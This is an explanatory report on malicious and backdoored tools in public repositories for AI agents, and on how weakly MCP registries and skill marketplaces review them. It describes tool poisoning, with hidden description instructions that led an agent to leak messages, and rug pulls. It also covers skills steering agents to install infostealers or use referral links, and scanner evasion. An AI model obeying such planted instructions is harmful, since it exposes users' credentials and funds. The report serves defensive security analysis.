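# Backdoored tools in open repositories for AI agents, and the lack of central code review

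## Agent tools, tool repositories and backdoors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks by calling tools. The model alone only produces text, and a tool is an add-on that lets the agent do something else, such as send an email, query a database or edit a file. Many tools come from strangers, who publish them in public tool repositories for others to install. Some publishers add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the tool's user. No single body examines all the tools, or all their updates, before people install them.

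The two main kinds of tool are MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between AI applications and outside software. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), says that the AI company Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and that it is the de facto standard. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and two months later made the format an open standard so that other developers' agents could use the same folders.

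### One request, from the user to the tool and back

Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting minutes to a colleague, and the agent has an MCP server for email. A component called a client, inside the application that the user sees, exchanges messages with the server. The steps below follow the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification on tools.

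1. The client asks the server what it offers. The server replies with a list, and each entry has a name, a description in plain words and a schema of the inputs it expects (here a recipient, a subject and a body).
2. The application puts these entries into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything. The user's request goes there too.
3. The model picks the email function and fills in the inputs.
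4. The client sends the call to the server, ideally after asking the user.
5. The server's code runs. It logs in to the mail provider with the user's credentials and sends the message.
6. The server returns a result, which the model reads before it answers the user or makes another call.

The model never accesses the mail account directly. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, treat the application in the middle as the security boundary and describe human approval of each call as the primary and often the only line of defence. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse calls, but does not require it. Even when users are asked to approve a call, they see at best the recipient and the text of the email, and would see the same thing if the code behind the function also sent a copy somewhere else.

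Text written by the tool's publisher reaches the model in the description at step 2 and in the result at step 6. The model receives the description before it has chosen any tool. Tool poisoning is the practice of hiding instructions to the model in that description. A design principle in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation is that a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A poisoned description gets around this because the model that reads it can see the whole conversation and call the other servers. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's descriptions led an agent to leak WhatsApp messages through a second, trustworthy server.

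### Where the code runs, and with whose permissions

The email server could be local or remote. A local MCP server runs on the user's machine and typically serves one application there. A remote one runs on a computer that its operator controls and serves many users over the internet. Both kinds are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP Registry taken in August 2026, found a downloadable package in 73.1% of version records and a remote address in 35.9%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some tools come in both forms.

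A local server has the same privileges as the application that starts it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. On an ordinary computer, these are usually the privileges of the logged-in user. An email tool can therefore read the user's documents and access keys and open its own network connections, none of which it needs to send meeting minutes. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running such servers in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a program can reach. It does require applications that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and wait for the user's approval. The user then knows that code is about to run, but learns very little about what it does.

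A remote server works with what the agent sends and whatever account access the user has granted, but it cannot directly open files on the user's disk. The account access can be broad. NSA writes that users of the GitHub MCP server grant blanket access that can extend to reading and writing all their code repositories, including private ones. Users have no copy of a remote server's code to inspect, and the operator can replace that code at any time.

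### Why a skill's prose acts like code

A skill is much simpler. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by ordinary prose. Scripts and reference documents are optional. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When it decides that a skill fits the task, it loads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only when it needs them.

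An email skill might tell the agent to put the minutes into a house style, look up the colleague's address in a contacts file and then run a bundled script that sends the message. The agent can already open files and run commands, so the skill only supplies the directions. In a conventional program, an English comment beside the code has no effect on what the machine does. But a language model does not firmly separate text to read from orders to carry out, so a sentence that tells the agent to copy a file to some address can have much the same effect as a line of script that copies it. The effect is less certain than with real code, because the model may refuse or misunderstand. It also depends on the agent's permissions. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that identical skill text can carry different capabilities in different installations.

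Most skills contain only prose. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for scripts in skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. They found at least one in 11.8% to 15.7% of skills on GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, and in 44.1% of those on ClawHub, the repository for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. A check that looks only at script files would therefore have nothing to examine in most skills. Yet the prose often refers to privileged actions, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials. Xiong and Zhang found signs of such actions in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Their detector counts weak evidence (a web address can count as network access), so the figure describes what skills mention, not what they do once installed.

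Anthropic explains that Claude can run a skill's bundled scripts without loading them into context, which saves tokens. This also means that code may run without the user or the model having read it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically grants it the user's full local privileges with minimal scrutiny. The skill format also has an experimental field where a skill's author can list tools as pre-approved, though agents differ in whether they support it.

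### Hosts, indexes, source repositories and package registries

People in this field use "registry" for several different things. Some tool repositories, such as ClawHub, are hosts, which store the tools' files. Others are indexes, which only link to files kept elsewhere. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, for example, refer users to external repositories, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Those are mostly source repositories, the GitHub projects that hold a tool's code and its history. Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are older public stores of software libraries. They are not specific to agents, but developers distribute many MCP servers through them.

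The official MCP Registry is an index of tools and does not store their code. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, illustrates this with one of SafeDep's own tools. The registry's record for version 1.12.16 links to the source repository on GitHub and names a container image, which packages a program with what it needs to run and is stored separately. An application that installs the tool reads the record and fetches the image, while a user who wants to know what the tool does reads the source on GitHub. Nothing in the record proves that the image was built from that source. Other marketplaces can then copy the record, so that one tool appears in four or five places, each run by a different operator.

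Responsibility for checking tools is also spread out. The Model Context Protocol project verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a tool's name, but leaves code scanning to package registries and downstream marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed even though they had disappeared from the linked repositories. *@skills* (2026) describes aggregators that re-host large collections of other people's skills, alongside official collections from companies such as Amazon's cloud division AWS (138 skills) and Google (92).

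### How large the repositories have become

The official MCP Registry opened in preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry's contents for 89 days and recorded a more than fivefold increase between the end of April and the end of July 2026. ClawHub nearly doubled in size between March and June, then grew more slowly.

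| Repository | Date in 2026 | Tools listed | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | 30 April | 3,510 | *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* |
| Official MCP Registry | 28 July | 18,966 | *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* |
| Official MCP Registry | August | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| ClawHub | 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
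| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| SkillsDirectory | 9 March | 36,109 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Skills.sh | 9 March | 86,800 | Holzbauer and colleagues |

These counts are rough. Holzbauer and colleagues reported 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March, eleven days before the much higher first figure in the table. ClawHub grew fastest in March, which may explain part of the gap, but Xiong and Zhang also had to reconstruct their March number from archived records and later creation dates. For the official registry, SafeDep once reported 64.7 million entries for only 1,691 underlying packages, which it attributed to automated republishing. Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and got 72,606 version records, so SafeDep's entry count does not reflect the registry's present size.

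Totals across marketplaces often count the same item more than once. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 414,733 MCP server entries from many marketplaces before duplicates were removed. The figure for skills is better, since Holzbauer and colleagues counted 238,180 after discarding identical copies, although a copy with one altered character still counts as a new skill.

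### Malice, mistakes and two kinds of assurance

A vulnerability is an unintended weakness that an attacker could exploit, while a backdoor is put there deliberately. NSA gives the example of a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, which accepted unverified input and so let attackers run code through it until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Liu and colleagues found a backdoor in a calculator skill, where a concealed connection handed control of the machine to an attacker. Both could cause the same damage, and telling them apart requires inferring intent. For example, a tool that reads a secret key from the computer's settings may be doing its job or stealing the key. Liu and colleagues therefore call a skill malicious only if it shows behaviour such as credential theft and its construction points to deliberate abuse instead of a bug.

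Any method of detecting malicious tools will flag some legitimate tools and miss some malicious ones. Its precision is the share of flagged tools that are malicious, and its recall is the share of malicious tools that it flags.

Code integrity is the assurance that the code that runs is exactly the code that someone published or reviewed. The usual way to check it is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes. For one type of Model Context Protocol (MCP) package, the publisher must state a hash, and according to the MCP documentation, applications check the file against it before installing. Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact version, ideally by its hash. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file.

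A safety review judges whether a tool's code and instructions do only what they should. Signatures, hashes and attestations don't establish this. For example, a publisher could write an email tool that forwards every message to the publisher's own address, sign the release and attach an accurate attestation. The signature would be valid, the hash would match and the attestation would name the true source, even though the tool steals mail. Xiong and Zhang make the general point that signed provenance certifies something narrow, which doesn't include safety.

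Review without integrity fails because a tool can change after it is approved. The NSA notes that in the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. Someone who reviewed it at installation would have been right to approve it. A change like this, made after users have come to trust a tool, is called a rug pull. Pinning guards against rug pulls when the user holds the files, but offers little protection with a remote server, because the code stays with the operator. Central review, in the strict sense, means that one responsible body reviews the safety of every tool and every update before users can install it. It also needs integrity to be useful, because an approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw.

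## What is checked before a tool is listed

Repositories differ widely in what a developer must show before listing the email tool. The table compares the official MCP Registry, ClawHub, Skills.sh (an index of skills run by the cloud company Vercel), and Smithery (a commercial index of MCP servers).

| Repository | Rules as of | What the publisher must show | Tool's files | Security check before listing |
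|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | November 2026 | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Linked | None on the code |
| ClawHub | November 2026 | Access to the ClawHub account that owns the name | Stored | Automated, on every release |
| Skills.sh | 2026 | A public source repository | Linked | Outside audits that can hide a skill from search but do not block it |
| Smithery | August 2026 | A working web address | Linked | None in the publishing guide |

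### The official registry checks names

Publication in the official MCP Registry takes five steps, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

1. The developer puts the program on a public package registry such as npm, or runs it at a public web address. The source code may stay closed.
2. The developer chooses a name tied to an identity. A GitHub user called alice gets names that begin with io.github.alice, and the owner of example.com gets names that begin with com.example.
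3. The developer proves control of that identity. For a GitHub name, this means logging in to GitHub. For a domain, the developer places a public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website, and signs the login with the matching private key.
4. The developer writes the chosen name into the package as well, and the registry checks that the two match. Otherwise anyone could list a stranger's npm package as their own.
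5. The registry publishes a record with the name, the description, the place to get the tool and the instructions for starting it.

Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, but according to Model Context Protocol, that meant members could overwrite the organisation's entries.

None of the five steps checks what the tool does. The same guidance tells publishers that their access tokens need no permissions for source repositories, because the registry "never reads or writes your code". Socket, a software security company, quotes Tadas Antanavicius, one of the registry's leads, as saying that the project would start by leaving concerns about source code to package registries. Code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would wait for later versions.

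Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* of April 2026 does not list code reviews among its active work items, which include uptime monitoring, sorting reported issues and outreach to popular developers. The charter names two leads and two other members, who meet for half an hour a week.

Model Context Protocol warns in the registry's moderation policy that users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", since the registry is a community project with limited capacity. Its maintainers will remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers that are merely badly written or have security vulnerabilities. Anyone can report an entry through GitHub, but its publisher cannot delete it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its record as deleted but leave it readable, so that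 marketplaces can see the change and drop their own copies.

### What falls between the layers

Some tools get past both the package registries and the marketplaces to which the official registry leaves the scanning.

The lack of review is clearest for remote servers, which may have no package for npm or PyPI to scan. Just over a quarter of the version records in Kraishan's census had no package, so this first layer of checks does not apply to them.

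Even when a tool has a package, the package registry may miss instructions aimed at the model. Li and Gao (2025) point out in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that tool descriptions are ordinary text, which static analysis (automatically examining code without running it) does not cover. A package with harmless code can therefore contain a poisoned description.

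The official registry's designers intend applications to read from marketplaces, not from the registry directly. Model Context Protocol states only that marketplaces "can implement" additional security checks, and no rule requires them to. Some marketplaces are selective, such as GitHub, which asks developers who have published in the official registry to email it if they also want a place in its own, smaller one. Another marketplace could copy every new record once an hour and check nothing. Users who saw an unscanned tool on this second site might reasonably assume that somebody had checked it.

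### What a verified name proves

A verified name shows that whoever published the record controlled a particular GitHub account or domain at the time, but not who that person is or what the code does. An attacker can open a new GitHub account and get a correctly verified name for a tool that steals mail. The check helps stop people from publishing under another developer's exact name, and it gives investigators an account to trace. It does not protect against a dishonest developer or a thief who has taken over an honest developer's account.

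It also does little to prevent misleading names. Developers often mark an npm package as an MCP server by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of the service it connects to, but no authority assigns these endings. An attacker can therefore add a plausible ending to the name of a trusted package, which Li and Gao call affix-squatting. They found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. These groups show where users could confuse packages, but they are not necessarily attacks, because two honest developers may well write separate tools for the same service.

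On ClawHub, publishers of plugins, which are packaged extensions for OpenClaw, can use an organisation's prefix only if they have access to the ClawHub account that owns it. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a company that finds its name already taken can open a public claim with proof of ownership, which ClawHub's staff will review. Companies therefore have to notice such cases themselves. ClawHub also stops publishers from giving their skills certain topic labels, including "official", "verified" and "audited".

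Identity checks can be faulty. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes several faults in the official registry's software. One caused the registry to skip the ownership check on container images in some circumstances. Another could let someone running a different copy of the registry publish under a victim's GitHub name.

### Links that outlive their owners

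The file behind a link can also change hands after an index has accepted it. To measure how often this could happen, Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six repositories in June and July 2025. Two of the repositories, Smithery and npm, stored files at the time. The other four only linked to files, almost always on GitHub, and Li and Gao tested every link.

Researchers looked for two situations in which a stranger could take over a listed tool's address. In the first, the developer has deleted their GitHub account, but the index still lists the tool. GitHub releases the old username after 90 days, so a stranger can register it and put a new project at the same address. In the second, the developer has renamed their account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but the forwarding ends if someone else takes the old username and recreates the project there.

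| Index | Invalid links | Listings exposed by a deleted account | Listings exposed by a renamed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1,379 links | 212 | 304 |

The 516 exposed listings are about 1% of the 52,539 in the four indexes. Li and Gao did not try to take over any of the accounts and report no case in which an attacker had done so, so the figures count opportunities for takeover as of mid-2025. A renamed account is the harder of the two to notice because its link still works. In 139 of the renamed-account cases, the index also listed a server of the same name under the developer's new account, and users had no indication of which entry was at risk.

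Some developers on the index mcp.so also exposed their own GitHub access tokens by pasting them into the setup examples they posted for their servers. Among 5,659 examples, Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working one could potentially have altered the developer's projects, including the listed tool. Li and Gao reported this to mcp.so and got no reply, but when they repeated the search they found only one token, which had expired.

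A simple automatic test would have caught the dead links and most likely the tokens. Finding either doesn't require judging whether a tool is safe.

### Skills.sh and Smithery

Skills.sh has no upload step. A developer puts a skill in a public source repository, and other people install it from there with a command-line program. Skills.sh indexes these skills and ranks them by anonymous install counts. New skills may take time to appear. The documentation of one listed project, react-native-nitro-google-signin, advises asking the maintainers for a listing through GitHub.

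Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills, and each skill's page shows their results. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, a skill flagged as malicious disappears from search and from the rankings. Its page stays up with a warning, and a user who arrives by a direct link can still install it. The install program also displays the audit results before it adds a skill.

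How a developer gets an entry taken down is less clear. In April 2026, users on the Vercel Community forum asked how to remove obsolete skills and why a deleted one still appeared.

Smithery requires even less, according to its publishing guide. The developer enters the public web address of a running server, and Smithery scans the server to collect the names and descriptions of its functions for the listing page. The scan is not a security check, and if it fails, the developer can supply the same information in a file. A company can ask Smithery to verify it as the official vendor, but only after the server is public.

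*Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) reported that the company's MCP-Scan program covered every server on Smithery, with the results on each server's page. Smithery's August 2026 publishing guide does not require a clean scan for listing. A scan could not cover the code of a server submitted by web address.

### A test upload in 2025

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sites would stop a suspicious tool. The researchers wrote an MCP server with a function that reported the weather. The function's name and description were innocent, but when an agent called it, it ran a second function with a misleading name. The documentation openly stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how. The researchers then submitted the server's name and GitHub address to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, another index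 of MCP servers.

MCP.so, Smithery and Glama all accepted the server without a warning. MCP.so displayed no security labels at the time. Smithery marked servers that its automated tools had inspected. Glama gave every server a security label, and it labelled this one safe to use.

The second function in Song and colleagues' test contained no harmful operation. A scan for file theft or destructive commands would have found nothing, and Glama's label accurately described what the code did. The test therefore can't distinguish a scanner that misses attacks from one that correctly reports none, and it supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the sites lack stringent audits.

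Any reviewer who read the documentation would have learned that the server was built to imitate an attack, and would probably have asked about it before listing it. Apparently no one at any of the three sites did. This evidence comes from only one server, submitted in 2025. In the same paper's user study, 16 of the 20 participants thought that the platforms should act as security gatekeepers, a much larger role than these platforms were playing.

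If the researchers repeated the test on Smithery under the 2026 guide, they would submit a web address instead of a GitHub project. Smithery would then see the weather function's harmless description but none of the code behind it.

### ClawHub since February 2026

ClawHub has changed the most, and a statement about its checks needs a date.

The OpenClaw project announced a partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February 2026, according to OneClickClaw's *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade* (2026). VirusTotal collects verdicts on files from dozens of security vendors. OpenClaw said that VirusTotal would from then on scan every skill published on ClawHub.

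By March, ClawHub was also using a language model to review skills. In one result from 11 March, ClawHub (2026) rated a security-checking skill "suspicious" because its instructions had the agent download and run scripts from GitHub, which its listing didn't mention. The skill's purpose was plausible, according to the review.

These scans did not always finish before users could install a skill. In late April, a ClawHub page offered installation commands for a skill whose VirusTotal result was still pending, although ClawHub had already reviewed the skill and classified it as benign. In June, OpenClaw described the VirusTotal results as supporting evidence that did not replace its own analysis.

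As of late November, ClawHub checks every release before publishing it, including updates to existing tools. It first confirms that the developer may publish under the chosen name, then stores the files and runs automated security checks on exactly those files. Until the checks pass, the release does not appear in search and nobody can install or download it. ClawHub does not publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

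OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists three parts of the published audit. Two are scanners, SkillSpector and A.I.G, the second of which is used for skills and comes from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. The third is ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, which weighs the scanners' findings and checks whether a tool's stated purpose fits its contents and the access it requests. An email tool that requests a mail password would fit, but one that requests the user's cloud storage keys would need a justification. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because A.I.G cannot yet inspect them.

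Only the worst findings keep a release out. Others lead to a "Review" or "Warn" label and leave the decision to the user. OpenClaw cautions that even a release that passes is not guaranteed to be safe.

Human review happens mainly after a tool is listed. Signed-in users can report a listing for malicious content, impersonation or registering a name in bad faith. Under OpenClaw's policy, staff can then hide or delete the listing, block installations and ban the publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the system also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers and may penalize an account without a staff decision if the signs persist after a warning.

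As of late November 2026, therefore, one body uses software to check every ClawHub release before users can install it. This amounts to central review within a single repository. It does not cover the official MCP Registry, Skills.sh or Smithery, and a developer whose tool ClawHub rejects can still offer it through an index that has no such check.

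## How many malicious tools have been found

ClawHub began scanning its skills in February 2026, after attackers had uploaded a large amount of malware to it. Researchers who examined ClawHub around that time judged between 2% and 17% of its skills to be malicious, while studies of larger collections put the share well below 1%. Much of the gap arises because the studies counted differently and because a few publishers uploaded dozens or hundreds of skills each.

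### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's emergency response team (Antiy CERT), dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. A few more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from an account called hightower6eu.

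The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). The researcher Oren Yomtov examined the skills with an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February. The Hacker News reports that OpenSourceMalware, another research group, also flagged the campaign.

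The ClawHavoc skills were presented as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or keeping software up to date. Their documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section included an instruction to install a helper program first. That program was an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to the attacker. Because the user installed it separately, the skill's own files did not need to contain malware. Mac users got Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, the keys that developers use to log in to other computers, and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets.

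Many of the skills had the same name with a few random characters added, and 29 imitated ClawHub's name. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones. Nothing distinguished the attackers' accounts in advance from those of ordinary new publishers.

The other six skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Two were tools for searching a prediction market that seemed to work but also gave the attacker control of the user's machine during a normal search. A weather tool stole the agent's settings file, which can hold keys to paid AI services. The last three required a fake login program. Koi treated these three as a separate campaign, although on Macs they fetched their malware from the same server as ClawHavoc. The figure of 335 therefore depends partly on whether they are counted as part of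 ClawHavoc.

### Why the later totals are higher

Koi kept scanning as ClawHub grew, and by 16 February it had found a total of 824 malicious skills, including the original 341. ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills by then and had already removed most of the early malicious ones, so 7.7% (824 divided by 10,700) is not the share of skills that were malicious on that day.

Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, a figure that later papers often repeat. The count dates from 5 February, eleven days before Koi's count of 824, so ClawHub's growth can't explain why Antiy CERT's is higher. Antiy CERT included packages that were no longer available and may have counted several versions of one skill separately.

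A technical report from the security company Snyk makes this explanation more likely. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills hosted on ClawHub up to 3 February, counting each skill once regardless of how many versions it had. They gave their most serious warnings to only 534 skills, including all the malware they confirmed. The figure of 1,184 is therefore too high for a count of distinct skills, unless their detectors missed many malicious skills or attackers uploaded hundreds more within two days.

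Counts for a single account also vary. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu by early February and judged all of them malicious, whereas Antiy CERT lists 677 packages from the same account. A second account published 390. Together, these two accounts published 90% of the packages in Antiy CERT's total, and ten others published the remaining 117.

*SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 as roughly 20% of listed skills. They would be 41% of the 2,857 skills in Koi's audit, or 11% of the 10,700 that ClawHub had in mid-February. None of these percentages is very informative, because the 1,184 include packages that ClawHub had removed and the totals exclude them.

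Other researchers found far fewer malicious skills in the same repository. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 by hand, or 1.9% of those they analysed, but say they did not have time to review every skill their detectors flagged. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications, judged 49 "likely malicious", which is also 1.9%. Its examples include a shopping tool that collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own, which could be theft or a reckless way of doing what the tool promises. By contrast, Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in those first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

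### ClawHub after scanning began

The scans introduced in February did not keep every malicious skill out. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and identified five malicious skills still available for download.

Two of them posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after Koi's disclosure. They used the same fake-prerequisite trick, but with a new server and a different infostealer. A third skill delivered Atomic macOS Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server, which was still active, and included an oversized file that helped it get past the scanners.

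The other two made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering, and always to use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could sell later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

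OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that malicious skills got through but not how often. Its count also uses a broader definition of malware than usual. A researcher who looked only for stolen credentials and infected files would have counted the first three skills but missed money-radar, whose SKILL.md openly included an instruction to use referral links.

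### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues instead ran the suspicious skills to see what they did. In January 2026, mostly before ClawHavoc, they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills stored on GitHub. They then narrowed the collection in three steps.

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and had a language model look for instructions that manipulate the agent. This static analysis flagged 4,287 skills.
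2. They ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds. In this test, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as connecting to a server that their documentation didn't mention.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762. They called a skill malicious only if both thought it at least probable, which left 157.

The skills confirmed as malicious are 0.16% of the collection. Most of the 605 that the final review did not confirm were legitimate tools that do some of the same things as malware, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

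One actor was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). These skills impersonated 85 brands but shared 26 identical lines of text. The actor assured users that their credentials would never be transmitted, but installing a skill downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server.

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills, and the index operators removed every one. The researchers take this as independent confirmation of their judgements, but it is fairly weak evidence, since an operator has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported.

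### Testing the lower bound

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. To look for attacks they had missed, two researchers reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that static analysis had flagged but later steps had not confirmed. They classified 1.9% as missed attacks and 4.9% as legitimate security tools. They called the remaining 93.2% "dormant malware" whose triggers never fired during the test. Such a trigger might be a certain date or kind of computer.

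Taken literally, these percentages imply a far larger problem:

- dormant malware: 93.2% of 4,130, or about 3,849 skills
- missed attacks: 1.9% of 4,130, or about 78 skills
- confirmed malicious: 157 skills
- total: about 4,084 skills, or 4.2% of the collection

This total is 26 times the number confirmed. Liu and colleagues never state it, and much of their paper is hard to reconcile with it. If the total were right, 95% of the skills flagged by static analysis would be malicious. But the researchers ran the skills because static analysis "cannot reliably distinguish malicious intent from benign functionality".

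The sample's results are also hard to reconcile with those of the final review. The 4,130 unconfirmed skills include 605 that behaved suspiciously but that the final review did not confirm as malicious. A random tenth of the 4,130 should contain about 60 of these, and more than 30 of those 60 should be benign, because Liu and colleagues say most of the 605 were benign. But the reviewers found only about 20 legitimate tools in the whole sample.

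Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues write that the unconfirmed skills contain an unknown number of dormant threats. They reported only the 157 to the indexes, although the sample alone would have added about 390 malicious skills if the labels were right.

The most likely explanation is that "dormant" became a label for any suspicious-looking code that did not run. Ordinary programs often contain code that runs only on certain dates or computers. Under the paper's definition, a skill is malicious only if it shows signs of deliberate abuse, and a condition that was never triggered is not such a sign.

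The 1.9%, or eight skills in the sample, is easier to accept because the reviewers identified a specific kind of attack, in which one session stores harmful content and a later session runs it. Adding the estimated 78 to the 157 gives a total of about 235, or 0.24% of the collection, but the sample is so small that the total could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 310. There may be more among the 94,093 skills that static analysis never flagged. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, that would add another 94. The evidence therefore supports treating 157 as a lower bound, but it does not support a total in the thousands.

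### The official MCP Registry

The broadest evidence on MCP servers comes from Kraishan's August 2026 census. Kraishan could obtain source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, about two thirds. An automated scanner searched this code for 31 patterns that indicate eight classes of problem, but Kraishan did not run any of the servers.

The scanner found no tool poisoning. From this, Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers contain the overt kind of poisoning that researchers have demonstrated. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner looked for poisoning in tool descriptions, which it could extract from the code of only 4,238 of the 13,051 source repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%. Overt poisoning would still be rare, but Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner could miss disguised instructions entirely.

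Weaknesses were much more common. The scanner reported at least one serious weakness in 11.14% of servers, but many of the reports were false alarms. To correct for these, Kraishan checked 294 reports by hand and multiplied each weakness class's share by the proportion of reports that were real.

| Serious weakness | Servers flagged | Reports that were real | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts connections without proper access controls | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
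| Passes a user's credentials on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| May run a user's input as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

Together these come to about 7.6% of servers. This figure is approximate because the correction is based on one person's judgement of 42 reports in each class.

These weaknesses are vulnerabilities, not backdoors. A developer who forgets to require a password on an email server puts its users at risk but gains nothing from the mistake. Kraishan attributes most of the exposure to careless default settings in the templates that developers start from.

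A backdoored server could have proper access controls and match none of the eight classes. The census therefore does not estimate how many servers steal data, and its 7.6% is not comparable to the 0.16% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

### Comparing the estimates

ClawHub's automated review had rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious as of 31 May, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Koc and colleagues say this is not an estimate of how common malicious skills are, because the verdicts are automated and not checked by humans. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills from public repositories, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*).

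| Count by | Repository | Date in 2026 | What was counted | Method | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January | Malicious behaviour with signs of intent | Static analysis, test runs, two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub | 1 February | Malicious skills | Audit with an AI agent, validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
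| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, including removed skills | 3 February | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | Scan, then partial manual review | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
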